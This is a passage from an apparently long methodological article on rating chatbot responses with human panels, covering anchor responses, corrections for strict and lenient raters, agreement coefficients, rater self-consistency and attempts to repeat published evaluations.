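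The method rests on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that people use the scale in the same way for the vignettes and for the real question. This assumption is more plausible for chatbots than for surveys, because the anchors and the test items are the same kind of thing. Survey respondents, by contrast, rate both themselves and imaginary strangers. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone perceives the same level of quality in a vignette, apart from random error. For chatbots, this assumption is harder to meet than the first. If the strong anchor is long and warm, a rater who likes brisk answers will score it low, and the correction will make that rater look strict about everything.

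King and colleagues also tried a shortcut, asking people to pick the vignette closest to their own situation. It worked less well, partly because people struggled to keep all the vignettes in mind. Raters asked to match a response to the closest of five samples would probably have the same trouble.

### Putting two tests on one scale

If two tests share some items, the analyst can use those items to convert scores from one test to the scale of the other. Examiners do this with different versions of an exam by including some of the same questions in each. The following example uses invented numbers. A developer tested an old chatbot in January and a new one in June, with the same two anchor responses in both tests.

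| | January average | June average |
|---|---|---|
| Weak anchor | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Strong anchor | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Old chatbot | 3.8 | |
| New chatbot | | 3.2 |

The new chatbot appears to be worse, but both anchors also scored lower in June, perhaps because of stronger competitors in that test. The distance between the anchors was 2.4 points in January and 2.0 in June, so one June point is worth 2.4 / 2.0 = 1.2 January points. The conversion is:

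January equivalent = 2.0 + 1.2 × (June score − 1.5)

For the new chatbot this gives 2.0 + 1.2 × 1.7 = 4.04, which is better than the old chatbot's 3.8.

The converted score is only as accurate as the anchors' averages, and with 24 raters an average can easily be off by 0.2. If the strong anchor had scored 3.7 in June, the new chatbot's January equivalent would be 3.85, and its lead would almost disappear. Using several anchors makes the conversion more stable, because the analyst can fit a line through all of them and spot any that lie far from it. For instance, a response about tax rules may have scored well in January and badly in June because the rules changed in between.

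The conversion also assumes that changing the other items in the test changes scores linearly. Cooper and Yamagishi's results are roughly consistent with this, since the low-ranked systems fell most and the best barely moved. The assumption must fail near the ends of the scale. A June score of 4.2 would convert to 5.24, which is above the top of the scale, so the anchors should bracket the scores that the developer wants to convert.

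A simpler solution for a single comparison is for the developer to save the old chatbot's responses and have the June raters score them alongside the new ones. Mapping is more useful for a long series of versions, when repeating every old test would cost too much.

### Building anchors for chatbot responses

Nearly all the evidence for unmarked anchors and for mapping comes from speech, audio and video. The 2025 and 2026 work on AI systems concerns descriptions of the points on a rating scale. Sayyad and colleagues used such descriptions for voice agents, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues used them for the completeness question on their form for written responses. Neither study compared raters who had the descriptions with raters who didn't. In 2022, Ji and colleagues had every rater score a chatbot that gave random replies. They used it to screen raters, but it would also have worked as an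 unmarked low anchor. The following advice is therefore inference.

Anchors can be real responses. The developer could have a large panel rate about 50 responses to varied prompts, then keep a set that raters agree on and that spans the scale. Good anchors for the middle will be the hardest to find, because an average of 3 can come from a panel split between high and low ratings.

Helpfulness and harmlessness need separate anchors, because a flat refusal to explain bomb-making belongs at the bottom of the helpfulness scale and the top of the harmlessness scale. Harmlessness anchors must include severe cases, even if today's chatbots rarely produce them. Otherwise, raters may treat a tasteless joke as the worst possible output.

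The anchors should answer different prompts from the test items, so that they don't become informal references. Raters who return for several sessions need new anchors of similar quality, because people remember striking answers. Anchors also take time. If a rater can read 12 responses in half an hour and the first three are warm-up, a pair of anchors takes up two of the nine useful ratings.

A developer can test whether the anchors help by having half the raters score the driving advice among weak responses and half among strong ones, with the same anchors in both sessions. If the two groups give the advice different raw scores but similar scores after mapping, the anchors are correcting for the effect of the surrounding responses.

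## Adjusting for strict and lenient raters

Suppose two chatbots are equally good, and two raters, one strict and one lenient, divide up ten responses from each to score. By chance, the strict rater gets most of chatbot A's responses.

| | Strict rater | Lenient rater | Raw mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 8 ratings, average 3.0 | 2 ratings, average 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Chatbot B | 2 ratings, average 3.0 | 8 ratings, average 4.0 | 3.8 |

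Chatbot B appears to be 0.6 points better, although each rater gave both chatbots the same average. More ratings wouldn't help if the split between raters stayed the same. To correct the scores by hand, the developer takes the midpoint of the two raters' averages, which is 3.5. Adding half a point to each of the strict rater's ratings and subtracting half a point from each of the lenient rater's then gives both chatbots a score of 3.5.

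Statistical methods do the same for large panels, without needing anchors.

### Standardized scores

The simplest method replaces each rating with its distance from that rater's own average:

standardized score = (rating − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation

If a strict rater averages 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a 4 from that rater becomes a standardized score of +2. If a lenient rater averages 4 with a standard deviation of 1, a 5 becomes only +1. The developer then averages the standardized scores for each chatbot.

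Subtracting each rater's average from their scores works if all raters saw responses of similar quality. Suppose two raters are equally strict, but chatbot A's responses deserve a 4 and chatbot B's a 3. The first rater scores eight of A's responses and two of B's, for an average of 3.8. The second scores two of A's and eight of B's, for an average of 3.2. Subtracting these averages reduces A's lead from 1 point to 0.64, because it removes part of the difference in quality as if it were leniency. If one rater saw only A and the other only B, the lead would fall to zero.

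Dividing by the standard deviation can also give a single rating too much weight. A rater who gives 29 responses a 4 and one response a 5 has a standard deviation of about 0.18, so the 5 becomes a standardized score of more than +5 and could outweigh several people's considered opinions. *ELQA* (2022), a collection of questions and answers about English, notes as a further limitation that the calculation ignores which answers belong to the same question.

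Assigning responses to raters in a better way helps more than standardizing their scores. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) simulated repeated tests using nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators. They measured how often a repeat kept the order of every pair of systems that had differed significantly the first time. For English–German, this happened about twice as often when one rater scored every system's translation of a document as when raters got an arbitrary mix. Standardizing helped a lot with the arbitrary mix, but usually only modestly when one rater scored every system's translation. The translators marked errors, which a formula turned into scores, so the gains may differ for ratings from 1 to 5.

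Comparing the raw and standardized rankings is a useful check on whether raters received an even mix of systems. In the text-only test of *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality*, the two rankings nearly matched, which suggests that they had. A large mismatch would be a reason to look at which raters scored which systems.

### The additive model

A more careful method estimates the quality of the responses and the strictness of the raters together:

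rating = quality of the response + bias of the rater + noise

A strict rater has a negative bias. Ratings also contain random error, or noise, and its typical size, called the rater's inconsistency, differs from person to person. According to *Notation for Subject Answer Analysis* (2019), video researchers proposed the bias term in 2014 and a year later let the noise depend on both the rater and the item. *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments* (Li, Bampis and colleagues, 2020) kept only the rater's part of the noise, which made the model easier to estimate.

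ITU includes this method in section A1-2.4 of BT.500 for difficult conditions such as crowdsourcing. The calculation goes in a loop:

1. Average the ratings of each response as a first estimate of its quality.
2. Average the differences between each rater's ratings and those estimates. This is the rater's bias.
3. Subtract the estimated quality and the bias from every rating. The standard deviation of what remains is the rater's inconsistency, σ.
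4. Estimate the quality of each response again, as a weighted average of the ratings minus the biases. Each rater's weight is 1/σ².
5. Update the biases and return to step 3, until the estimates stop changing.

ITU calls the result the "bias-subtracted consistency-weighted MOS" in the 2023 edition of P.910 (section 13.6). *ZREC: Robust Recovery of Mean and Percentile Opinion Scores* describes it as the procedure that ITU defines in P.913.

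Suppose the loop has produced these estimates for three members of a large panel, who then rate the advice about the father's driving:

| | Bias | Inconsistency (σ) | Weight (1/σ²) | Rating | Rating minus bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | −0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Rater B | +0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Rater C | 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The plain mean of the three scores is 2.67. The weighted mean is (4 × 3.5 + 4 × 3.5 + 1 × 1) / 9, or 3.22. Rater C's score still counts, but only a quarter as much as each of the others. ITU calls this "soft rejection" because it reduces a rater's influence without removing anyone. It can also reduce the influence of a rater who honestly disagrees with the others.

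Li, Bampis and colleagues tested the model on 22 sets of ratings, and it fitted every one better than plain averages or ITU's older methods did. In one set, from Netflix, a software fault had scrambled four viewers' scores. The BT.500 rejection rule rejected three of the four, while the model estimated high inconsistency for all four and gave their scores little weight. With the confidence interval formula that ITU later adopted, the average interval for this set was 0.57 wide, compared with 0.62 for plain averages.

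Each person's bias is measured only relative to the other raters. If the loop added a point to everyone's bias and subtracted a point from every response's quality, the model would fit the ratings equally well, so Li, Bampis and colleagues require the biases to sum to zero. As a result, a panel of equally lenient people will look unbiased, and no calculation on their ratings alone can detect their leniency.

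If everyone scores every response, subtracting the biases leaves the plain averages unchanged, because the biases cancel. Only the weights can then change a ranking, and they are risky in small panels. Step 3 compares each rater with averages that include that rater's own scores. With three raters, whoever starts closest to the averages gains weight, which pulls the averages closer to that person and adds more weight in the next round, until one rater has nearly all the weight. In a panel of 24, this shouldn't happen unless one person is far steadier than the rest. The language studies in Mei and colleagues' survey had a median of three annotators, and a study of that size should correct for bias but keep the weights equal.

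### Rasch models

The additive model treats ratings as continuous, so a strict rater takes the same amount off every response. But ratings can't go below 1 or above 5, so strictness has less effect near the ends of the scale. Rasch models account for this by predicting how likely a rater is to choose each rating. Examiners use them to separate an essay's quality from its marker's strictness.

For two neighbouring categories, k and the one below it, the formula is:

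log (Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

- Pₖ is the chance that the rater picks category k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the chance of the category below. The logarithm is the natural one.
- θ (theta) is the quality of the response.
- δ (delta) is the difficulty of the question. A high score for depth may be harder to earn than one for clarity. With a single question, δ can be zero.
- α (alpha) is the strictness of the rater. It has nothing to do with Krippendorff's alpha.
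- τₖ (tau) is the threshold for category k, which measures how hard it is to get from the category below into this one.

All these quantities are measured in logits. An output's odds of getting the higher of two adjacent ratings, rather than the lower, are multiplied by about 2.7 for each extra logit of quality and divided by the same number for each extra logit of rater strictness.

As an example, take a fairly good response with θ = 1, a question with δ = 0, and thresholds of −2, −1, 1 and 2 for categories 2 to 5. The formula gives these chances for three raters:

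| Rater | Bad (1) | Poor (2) | Fair (3) | Good (4) | Excellent (5) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (α = 1) | 3% | 20% | 54% | 20% | 3% | 3.0 |
| Average (α = 0) | 0% | 5% | 40% | 40% | 15% | 3.6 |
| Lenient (α = −1) | 0% | 1% | 15% | 42% | 42% | 4.2 |

The strict rater scores this response 0.6 points lower than the average rater does. For an outstanding response with θ = 4, the gap shrinks to 0.2 points, because both raters will probably give it a 5. Adding 0.6 to all the strict rater's scores would therefore overcorrect the scores of the best responses.

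*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied a Rasch model to OpenAI's ratings of news summaries. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models, on four qualities, each from 1 to 7. The Rasch model gave each rater separate thresholds, which helped show who stuck to the middle of the scale. T5 had the highest raw average of any language model, but after the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback scored higher than both T5 and the human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that severe raters had lowered some systems' scores.

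The new ranking is less certain than the method. Most raters had scored all 19 summaries of each article they read, so much of their strictness should already have cancelled out. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted a separate model for each source because they could not estimate a joint one, and separate fits don't automatically share a zero point. They present the work as a proof of concept.

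### Placing AI raters on a human scale

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used a Rasch model to compare the strictness of AI models and people. They started from an existing collection of 50,070 social media comments, which 11,143 people had rated on ten questions about hatefulness, ranging from whether a comment was respectful to whether it called for genocide. A model fitted to the human ratings alone put the comments, questions and people on one scale.

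Sachdeva and Boudol then had nine AI models answer the same questions about 70 of the comments, each with more than 200 human ratings. They fixed the hatefulness of the comments and the difficulty of the questions at the values estimated from human ratings, so the main unknown was how strict each AI model was.

A rater with a high α gives low scores, which for hatefulness means flagging less, and most people would call that lenient. All nine AI models had a lower α than the median human, so they flagged content more readily. Their values ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. Compared with a person at zero, GPT-5.4 had about 1.2 times the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers, and Llama about 3.6 times.

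The study measures human strictness on a scale. A developer could place a new employee or an AI model on that scale, with a margin of error, by having them score a few dozen items that many people have already rated. The same statistical model can also expose problems with the rating form. The genocide question originally had five answers, but people did not use them as an ordered scale, so the collection's creators merged them into two.

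A single strictness value doesn't fully describe a rater. When Sachdeva and Boudol let strictness vary by question, it differed significantly from the model's overall level in 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question. All nine models called comments hate speech more readily than their overall strictness predicted, but they were generally less ready than predicted to say that a comment dehumanized people or called for violence. All nine also flagged comments targeting Muslims more readily than predicted. Reversing the order of the questions made four models flag significantly less. People may react differently to these changes, but a strictness value measured with one form and set of items may not apply to another.

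Strictness may also drift during a session as raters tire or get used to the material. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticizes the usual models for ignoring the order in which raters work.

### When raters mean different things

The corrections described so far place all responses on a single scale from worse to better. They allow for raters who differ in strictness or consistency, but they assume that all raters agree on what the scale measures.

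Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, tested whether a single scale is enough to describe raters' judgments. Ten people each judged whether 3,000 Italian social media comments about immigration were racist. The lowest number of comments flagged by any rater was 379, and the highest was 1,575. A model that could sort the raters into groups, each with its own scale of racism, found two groups, of six people and four, whose scales had a correlation of only 0.60. Both groups included people who flagged many comments and people who flagged few, so adjusting for strictness would not have brought the groups into agreement.

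The groups agreed on comments full of insults and stereotypes and on neutral news, but differed most on political opinion. The ten raters had similar backgrounds, and another ten might have split differently or not at all. The model assigned each rater to a single group, although a person could share parts of each group's view. Still, the result is good evidence that a single scale can fail even with a fairly uniform panel.

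The same thing could happen with ratings of harm. Suppose six people rate two chatbot responses for harmfulness. The first politely gives dangerous advice about heart medicine, and the second tells a crude joke that endangers nobody. Four raters take harm to mean injury and give the first response a 5 and the second a 1. The other two take it to mean offence and give the opposite scores.

| | Dangerous advice | Crude joke |
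|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 3.67 | 2.33 |
| After one round of weighting | 4.56 | 1.44 |
| After two rounds | 4.97 | 1.03 |

Every rater averages 3, so the additive model identifies no strict or lenient raters. It classes the two minority raters as highly inconsistent, although each applied one meaning of harm throughout, and after two rounds their ratings have almost no effect on the scores. In a real test, the effect would be weaker because raters would agree about most responses. But the developer would still get a precise score for one meaning of harm and no sign that a third of the panel had used another. This is a practical concern because groups of people can also differ in how they use harm scales.

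The developer can check for the problem in the residuals, which are the ratings minus the estimated quality and the rater's bias. If the residuals are only noise, they should be almost uncorrelated between raters. If several raters' residuals rise and fall together, those raters probably share a view that the model doesn't account for. The developer should then report the groups' scores separately, or ask about injury and offence in separate questions.

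### The overlap these models need

No statistical model can separate strictness from quality if the groups of raters rated none of the same outputs. Suppose one group scores only chatbot A and another scores only chatbot B, and A averages half a point less. Either A is worse or its raters are stricter, and the ratings fit both explanations equally well.

When two raters score the same responses, differences in their strictness can be separated from differences in the quality of what they rated. If the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 0.7, one shared response measures the difference in strictness between two raters with a standard error of about 1 point, which is nearly useless. Twenty-five shared responses reduce it to 0.2. Raters don't all need to share the same responses, because two raters with none in common can be compared through a chain of raters who overlap. Riley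 and colleagues rotated seven translators through seven batches of German documents, so that raters A, B and C scored the first batch, B, C and D the second, and so on. Their six Chinese translators worked in two groups of three with no documents in common. Comparing strictness between those two groups requires an assumption, such as that the two batches were equally hard to translate or that the systems did equally well on both.

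Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per response, with enough overlap in what they rate to link all the raters. Riley and colleagues recommend one rater per response, because on a fixed budget this allows more documents and gave more stable rankings. These recommendations serve different goals. If a developer only wants to compare chatbots, each rater can score all the answers to a prompt so that differences in strictness cancel out. But the developer needs the overlap to score each response or find out which raters are strict.

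A developer can get both by giving each rater all the chatbots' answers to a few prompts and adding some responses that other raters also score, such as the anchors from the previous section. If crowd raters each score only ten responses, they will have too few in common to estimate each rater's strictness precisely, so it is safer to give every rater an even mix of chatbots and rely less on the correction.

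## Measuring agreement between raters and consistency within one rater

Even after an analyst corrects for strictness, two raters will still give some responses different scores. The simplest measure of agreement is percent agreement, the share of responses that both raters put in the same category. But it counts matches that happen by luck, as when raters click at random, and it treats a 4 against a 5 the same as a 1 against a 5.

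A practice exercise in the survey by Mei and colleagues shows how much luck can matter. Their coders matched the lead researchers on 81% of yes-or-no questions and 69% of questions with several options. Cohen's kappa, which discounts lucky matches, was almost the same for both, at 0.51 and 0.52, because people match by luck more often when they have only two options. (A sample report in the same paper gives 73% and 0.54 for the yes-or-no questions, so the exact figures are uncertain.)

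### What each coefficient corrects for

Cohen's kappa compares the agreement between two raters with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each category. Suppose one rater calls 60% of responses helpful and the other calls 50% helpful. They would agree by chance on 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 50%, of responses. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6.

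Plain kappa ignores the order of the categories. Weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily, usually by the square of the distance between the two ratings, so a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 4 and 5.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The expected disagreement is the disagreement between ratings paired at random from the whole pool. The analyst chooses how to measure the distance between two ratings, often using the squared difference for ratings from 1 to 5. Alpha can be calculated for any number of raters, even when some ratings are missing, so it suits crowd panels in which each person scores only some of the responses.

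Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two categories, chance agreement is 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of responses that the raters put in one of them. This is 0.5 when the categories are equally common and close to zero when one is rare. Gwet reasons that raters guess only on hard items, and that a lopsided split suggests few items were hard. AC2 is the weighted version for ordered scales.

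The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) treats ratings as numbers and measures the share of their variation that comes from differences between items. Of its two main versions, one measures consistency and ignores differences in raters' strictness, while the other measures absolute agreement and counts those differences as error.

An extreme example shows how much the choice matters. A lenient rater scores 100 responses, giving each of the scores 2, 3, 4 and 5 to 25 of them. A strict rater scores every response one point lower.

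| Measure | Counts near misses as partial agreement? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | No | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | No | −0.23 |
| Gwet's AC1 | No | −0.24 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences | Yes | 0.67 |
| Weighted kappa, squared differences | Yes | 0.71 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | Yes | 0.72 |
| Gwet's AC2, squared differences | Yes | 0.77 |
| ICC, consistency | Yes, and ignores strictness | 1.00 |

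For a five-point scale, the first three measures discard useful information. The right choice among the others depends on what the developer will do with the scores. If the same raters score two chatbots, their strictness cancels out in the comparison, so the consistency ICC is appropriate. If the developer compares scores with a fixed safety threshold, a one-point difference in strictness could change the decision, so the measure should count differences in strictness as error. Measures that use squared differences assume the steps of the scale are equal. Krippendorff's alpha has an ordinal version that avoids this assumption.

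### When harm is rare

Suppose two raters judge whether each of 100 responses is safe or harmful. Both rate the same 94 as safe, and each rates three as harmful that the other rates as safe.

| | Rater B: safe | Rater B: harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: safe | 94 | 3 |
| Rater A: harmful | 3 | 0 |

Percent agreement is 94%. The two coefficients give opposite impressions:

- For kappa, chance agreement is 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.9418, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418), or about −0.03.
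- For AC1, chance agreement is 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0582, so AC1 is (0.94 − 0.0582) / (1 − 0.0582), or about 0.94.

The raters agree that nearly all the responses are safe, but they never flagged the same response as harmful. A developer can use the ratings to judge whether harmful responses are rare, since both raters put the rate at 3%, but the ratings are nearly useless for deciding which responses to block. Two people who each flagged three responses at random would have no flags in common 91% of the time. Citing the AC1 of 0.94 as proof that the raters can recognize harm would be misleading.

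The kappa of −0.03 is also weak evidence, because it rests on only six flagged responses. If the raters had flagged one response in common and two others each, kappa would be 0.31. With two in common and one other each, it would be 0.66. Switching coefficients doesn't solve this. The developer should have the raters judge more responses that are likely to be harmful, and should publish the table of counts so that readers can calculate agreement for each category. Here, agreement is 97% for "safe" (188 of 194 ratings) and 0% for "harmful" (none of six).

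Alpha behaves like kappa in this example, at −0.03. Sayyad and colleagues blamed the same effect for the near-zero alphas in their voice-agent study.

### One rating and the average of many

Averaging several people's ratings cancels some of the noise, so an average is more reliable than the ratings in it. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings when a single rating has reliability r:

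reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a single rating has an ICC of 0.30, the average of three such ratings has a reliability of 0.90 / 1.60, or 0.56, and the average of ten has a reliability of 3.0 / 3.7, or 0.81. The last column of the table estimates how often the scores would rank two randomly chosen responses correctly, assuming quality and noise both follow bell curves.

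| Raters per response | Reliability | Right order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 68% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 77% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 86% |
| 20 | 0.90 | 90% |

A paper can therefore truthfully report an ICC of 0.90 for the average of 20 raters even though any one of them would put a third of pairs in the wrong order. A developer who reads the paper might wrongly decide that each rater is reliable and hire one per response. In Li and colleagues' study of grading scales, the ICC was 0.899 for the average of twelve students and an estimated 0.43 for one. A paper should state whether its ICC is for a single rater or an average, and how many ratings went into each average.

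The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent. If everyone on the panel overrates long answers, their shared bias looks like a real difference between responses. This raises the ICC, and adding raters can't remove the bias.

An ICC also depends on how much the responses differ in quality. In the example, quality accounts for 0.30 of the variance and noise for 0.70. If the same people rated responses closer in quality, with a quality variance of only 0.10, the ICC would fall to 0.10 / 0.80, or 0.13, even though their ratings would be no noisier.

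### When one person rates the same thing twice

Raters may disagree because their tastes differ or because their own ratings are inconsistent. Suppose two people have identical tastes, but each one's ratings correlate at only 0.6 with their own ratings of the same responses a week later. Their ratings will then correlate with each other at only about 0.6. To tell inconsistency from a difference in taste, a developer has to ask the same people to rate the same responses twice.

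In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such repeats in two existing datasets. They argue that the human feedback used to train chatbots often doesn't express real preferences. One dataset was PRISM, in which people scored chatbot replies in their own conversations. The other was *PluriHarms* (2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

Since PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, Ghafouri and colleagues searched for similar prompts that the same person had rated. They used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then paired prompts whose lists had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where identical prompts have a similarity of 1. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of such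 differences.

By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, and the median PluriHarms rater on 37%.

Some people gave the same reply very different scores on different occasions. One scored a reply to "Hello" (a greeting and an offer of help) at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored an accurate explanation of the rules for burying a geocache at 89 and 15. A third scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54.

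#### What the PRISM figures measure

Similar prompts can have different responses. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. In the other 71, a person may simply have preferred one response to the other, which is what ratings are meant to capture.

The overall rate is also unclear. A robustness check in the appendix uses the same similarity threshold but includes 43,933 pairs, 55% of them inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues report an average gap of 23.7 points for PRISM, which fits this larger pool better than a pool in which four-fifths of the gaps are below 15. Neither pool provides a rate for exact repeats.

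Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, the response and the model were all the same. The scores in these pairs differed by an average of 35 points, which is good evidence that large swings happen. The pairs can't show how often large swings happen, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent and don't say how many exact repeats received consistent scores. One person can also supply several pairs, as with the greeting, where three scores make three pairs.

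Ghafouri and colleagues then sorted the 44 pairs by probable cause:

- 25 were "non-attitudes", where the person had no real opinion, as with the greeting.
- 14 were "constructed preferences", where the person made up a judgment on the spot. The answer about Kanye West could seem balanced one day and evasive the next.
- Four were measurement errors. One person gave 47 and 1 to a reply that merely repeated the prompt, and had probably not read it carefully when giving the 47.
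- One was a real but unsettled opinion about a political statement.

The researchers inferred these causes without access to what the raters were thinking, and they acknowledge that other people might classify borderline cases differently. They also report that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude, but this was almost inevitable because they used the type of content to decide whether a person could plausibly have had an opinion. A rater might also have given a greeting a 10 because they had just seen a warmer one.

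#### What the PluriHarms figures measure

The 673 PluriHarms comparisons come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of those pairs differed in harm. In one of the four, the first prompt asks how a named school records grades, and the second asks what personal details the school keeps about pupils. Raters who scored the second prompt more than 15 points higher did what the researchers expected, yet the 35.7% inconsistency rate includes their comparisons. The detailed results imply that 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases were of this kind.

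A stricter count in the same paper is more informative. It includes gaps of more than 30 points between equivalent prompts, and gaps of more than 15 points in the wrong direction between prompts that differ in harm. Only 78 comparisons, or 11.6%, meet either criterion.

For the three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. A harmless pair about where Goldman Sachs executives studied lowered this figure, since the share was only 5% for that pair and 23% for the other two. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of the request.

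The prompts within each of those two pairs may not be equivalent. Both prompts in the second pair ask how to find weaknesses in an app, but one specifies "without exploiting them" and the other asks for detailed steps. A rater could reasonably consider the request for detailed steps riskier. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

#### The harm verdicts that changed

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the more inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They calculated this by repeatedly drawing five raters at random and taking the majority verdict, using a rating of 50 as the cutoff for harmful. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half.

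The published figure is uncertain because it may combine two counts. According to the appendix, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when only the more consistent raters voted, and on another 11 when only the less consistent raters voted. The total is 28 prompts, or 18.7%.

A bigger problem is that "inconsistent" means something different here. The researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. Someone who rates a mild privacy question 20 and a serious invasion of privacy 95 will tend to look inconsistent, while someone who rates both 90 will look consistent. This could explain why the "consistent" raters were harsher. The result is good evidence that a verdict from five people depends on who they are,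 but it isn't good evidence that unreliable people are lenient.

#### The researchers' replies

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention does not explain the swings, because inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear items, and because it varies with wording and type of content. They also argue that averaging many ratings leaves a bias, because inconsistent raters lean towards lower harm ratings. This second argument relies on the doubtful measure of variation within themes.

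They accept that a more elaborate statistical model could account for much of the inconsistency, but object that its causes need different remedies. A developer should discard a rating from someone with no opinion, but should reword the question if its wording determines the answer. They also acknowledge that nobody yet knows how common these problems are across training data, or whether filtering raters produces better chatbots.

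Their case for checking each rater's consistency is stronger than their estimates of how often raters are inconsistent. They suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. Repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 job. They recommend at least 15 repeats per person, which at 5% requires each person to rate at least 300 responses. If crowd raters each score ten responses, a developer can only measure the consistency of the panel as a whole.

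Background questions cannot replace repeated items, because age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeated items also have a limit, because a person who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every one of them.

### Repeating a whole study

A panel's average ratings can be consistent even if individual raters are inconsistent. The most direct way to test the averages is to repeat the study with new raters, but published papers rarely contain enough detail to do this. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* that other researchers could repeat only about 5% of human evaluations in language research from public information, or about 20% with help from the original researchers.

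A companion paper, *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023), describes how hard it was to get that help. The team wrote to the researchers behind 116 suitable papers and received replies for 39% of them, but enough information for only 20. Often the person who ran the study had moved on and nobody had kept the files. The team then chose six experiments to repeat and found flaws in five. Problems in the studies they examined included script errors and improvised interference during an experiment.

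*Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* found that, in the early repeats it could check, no experiment kept its full ranking of systems, although a few rankings on single qualities stayed the same.

Results from later rounds were more mixed. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight repeats of six studies. The table shows five of the six studies.

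| What people judged | Answer format | Raters (original / repeat) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability of questions and answers about children's stories | 1 to 5 | 5 / 5 | All three averages fell by 0.6 to 0.9; same order |
| Whether rewritten sentences kept their meaning | 0 to 100 | 6 / 6 | The top system fell from 90 to 46 and came last |
| Errors in scientific definitions | Yes or no | 2 / 2 | One system's error rate rose from 16% to 57% |
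| Informativeness of summaries | Best and worst of four | 7 / 7 | Almost identical scores; same order |
| Which of two outputs is closer in meaning to the original | A or B | Unknown / 120 in each of two repeats | Same order both times |

The readability study used absolute ratings from 1 to 5, and its results fit the evidence from speech and television that an average score is harder to reproduce than a ranking. The best generated questions and answers scored 4.71 in the original and 3.85 in the repeat, so a developer with a pass mark of 4 would have reached opposite decisions. The repeat of the study of rewritten sentences did not reproduce the ranking either. Five of its six systems had originally scored within about five points of each other, so some changes of order were likely, but this doesn't explain a fall of 44 points.

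Across the rounds from 2023 to 2025, studies with more raters tended to produce more similar scores when repeated. Belz and colleagues measured the spread between runs as a percentage of the average score. It was below 23% in 13 of the 14 comparisons with at least seven raters. The spread averaged 16% for relative judgments and 23% for direct ratings, but the studies also differed in task and number of raters, so this is weak evidence about the effect of rating format.

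Some of the teams that ran these repeats published fuller accounts. Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, had people rank three explanations for each of 40 fact-checks and broadly confirmed the original conclusions. Van Miltenburg and colleagues (2024), in *ReproHum*, confirmed the original findings about fluency but found lower agreement between raters. They then added eight more raters and found so much variation among them that they questioned what it means to reproduce such a study.

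Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *ReproHum #0927-03*, could not reproduce an earlier study's fluency results. They then recruited a broader range of raters, had the same people rate again at different times, and changed the definition of fluency. They concluded that the original study had collected too few ratings and that the task may have been ambiguous.

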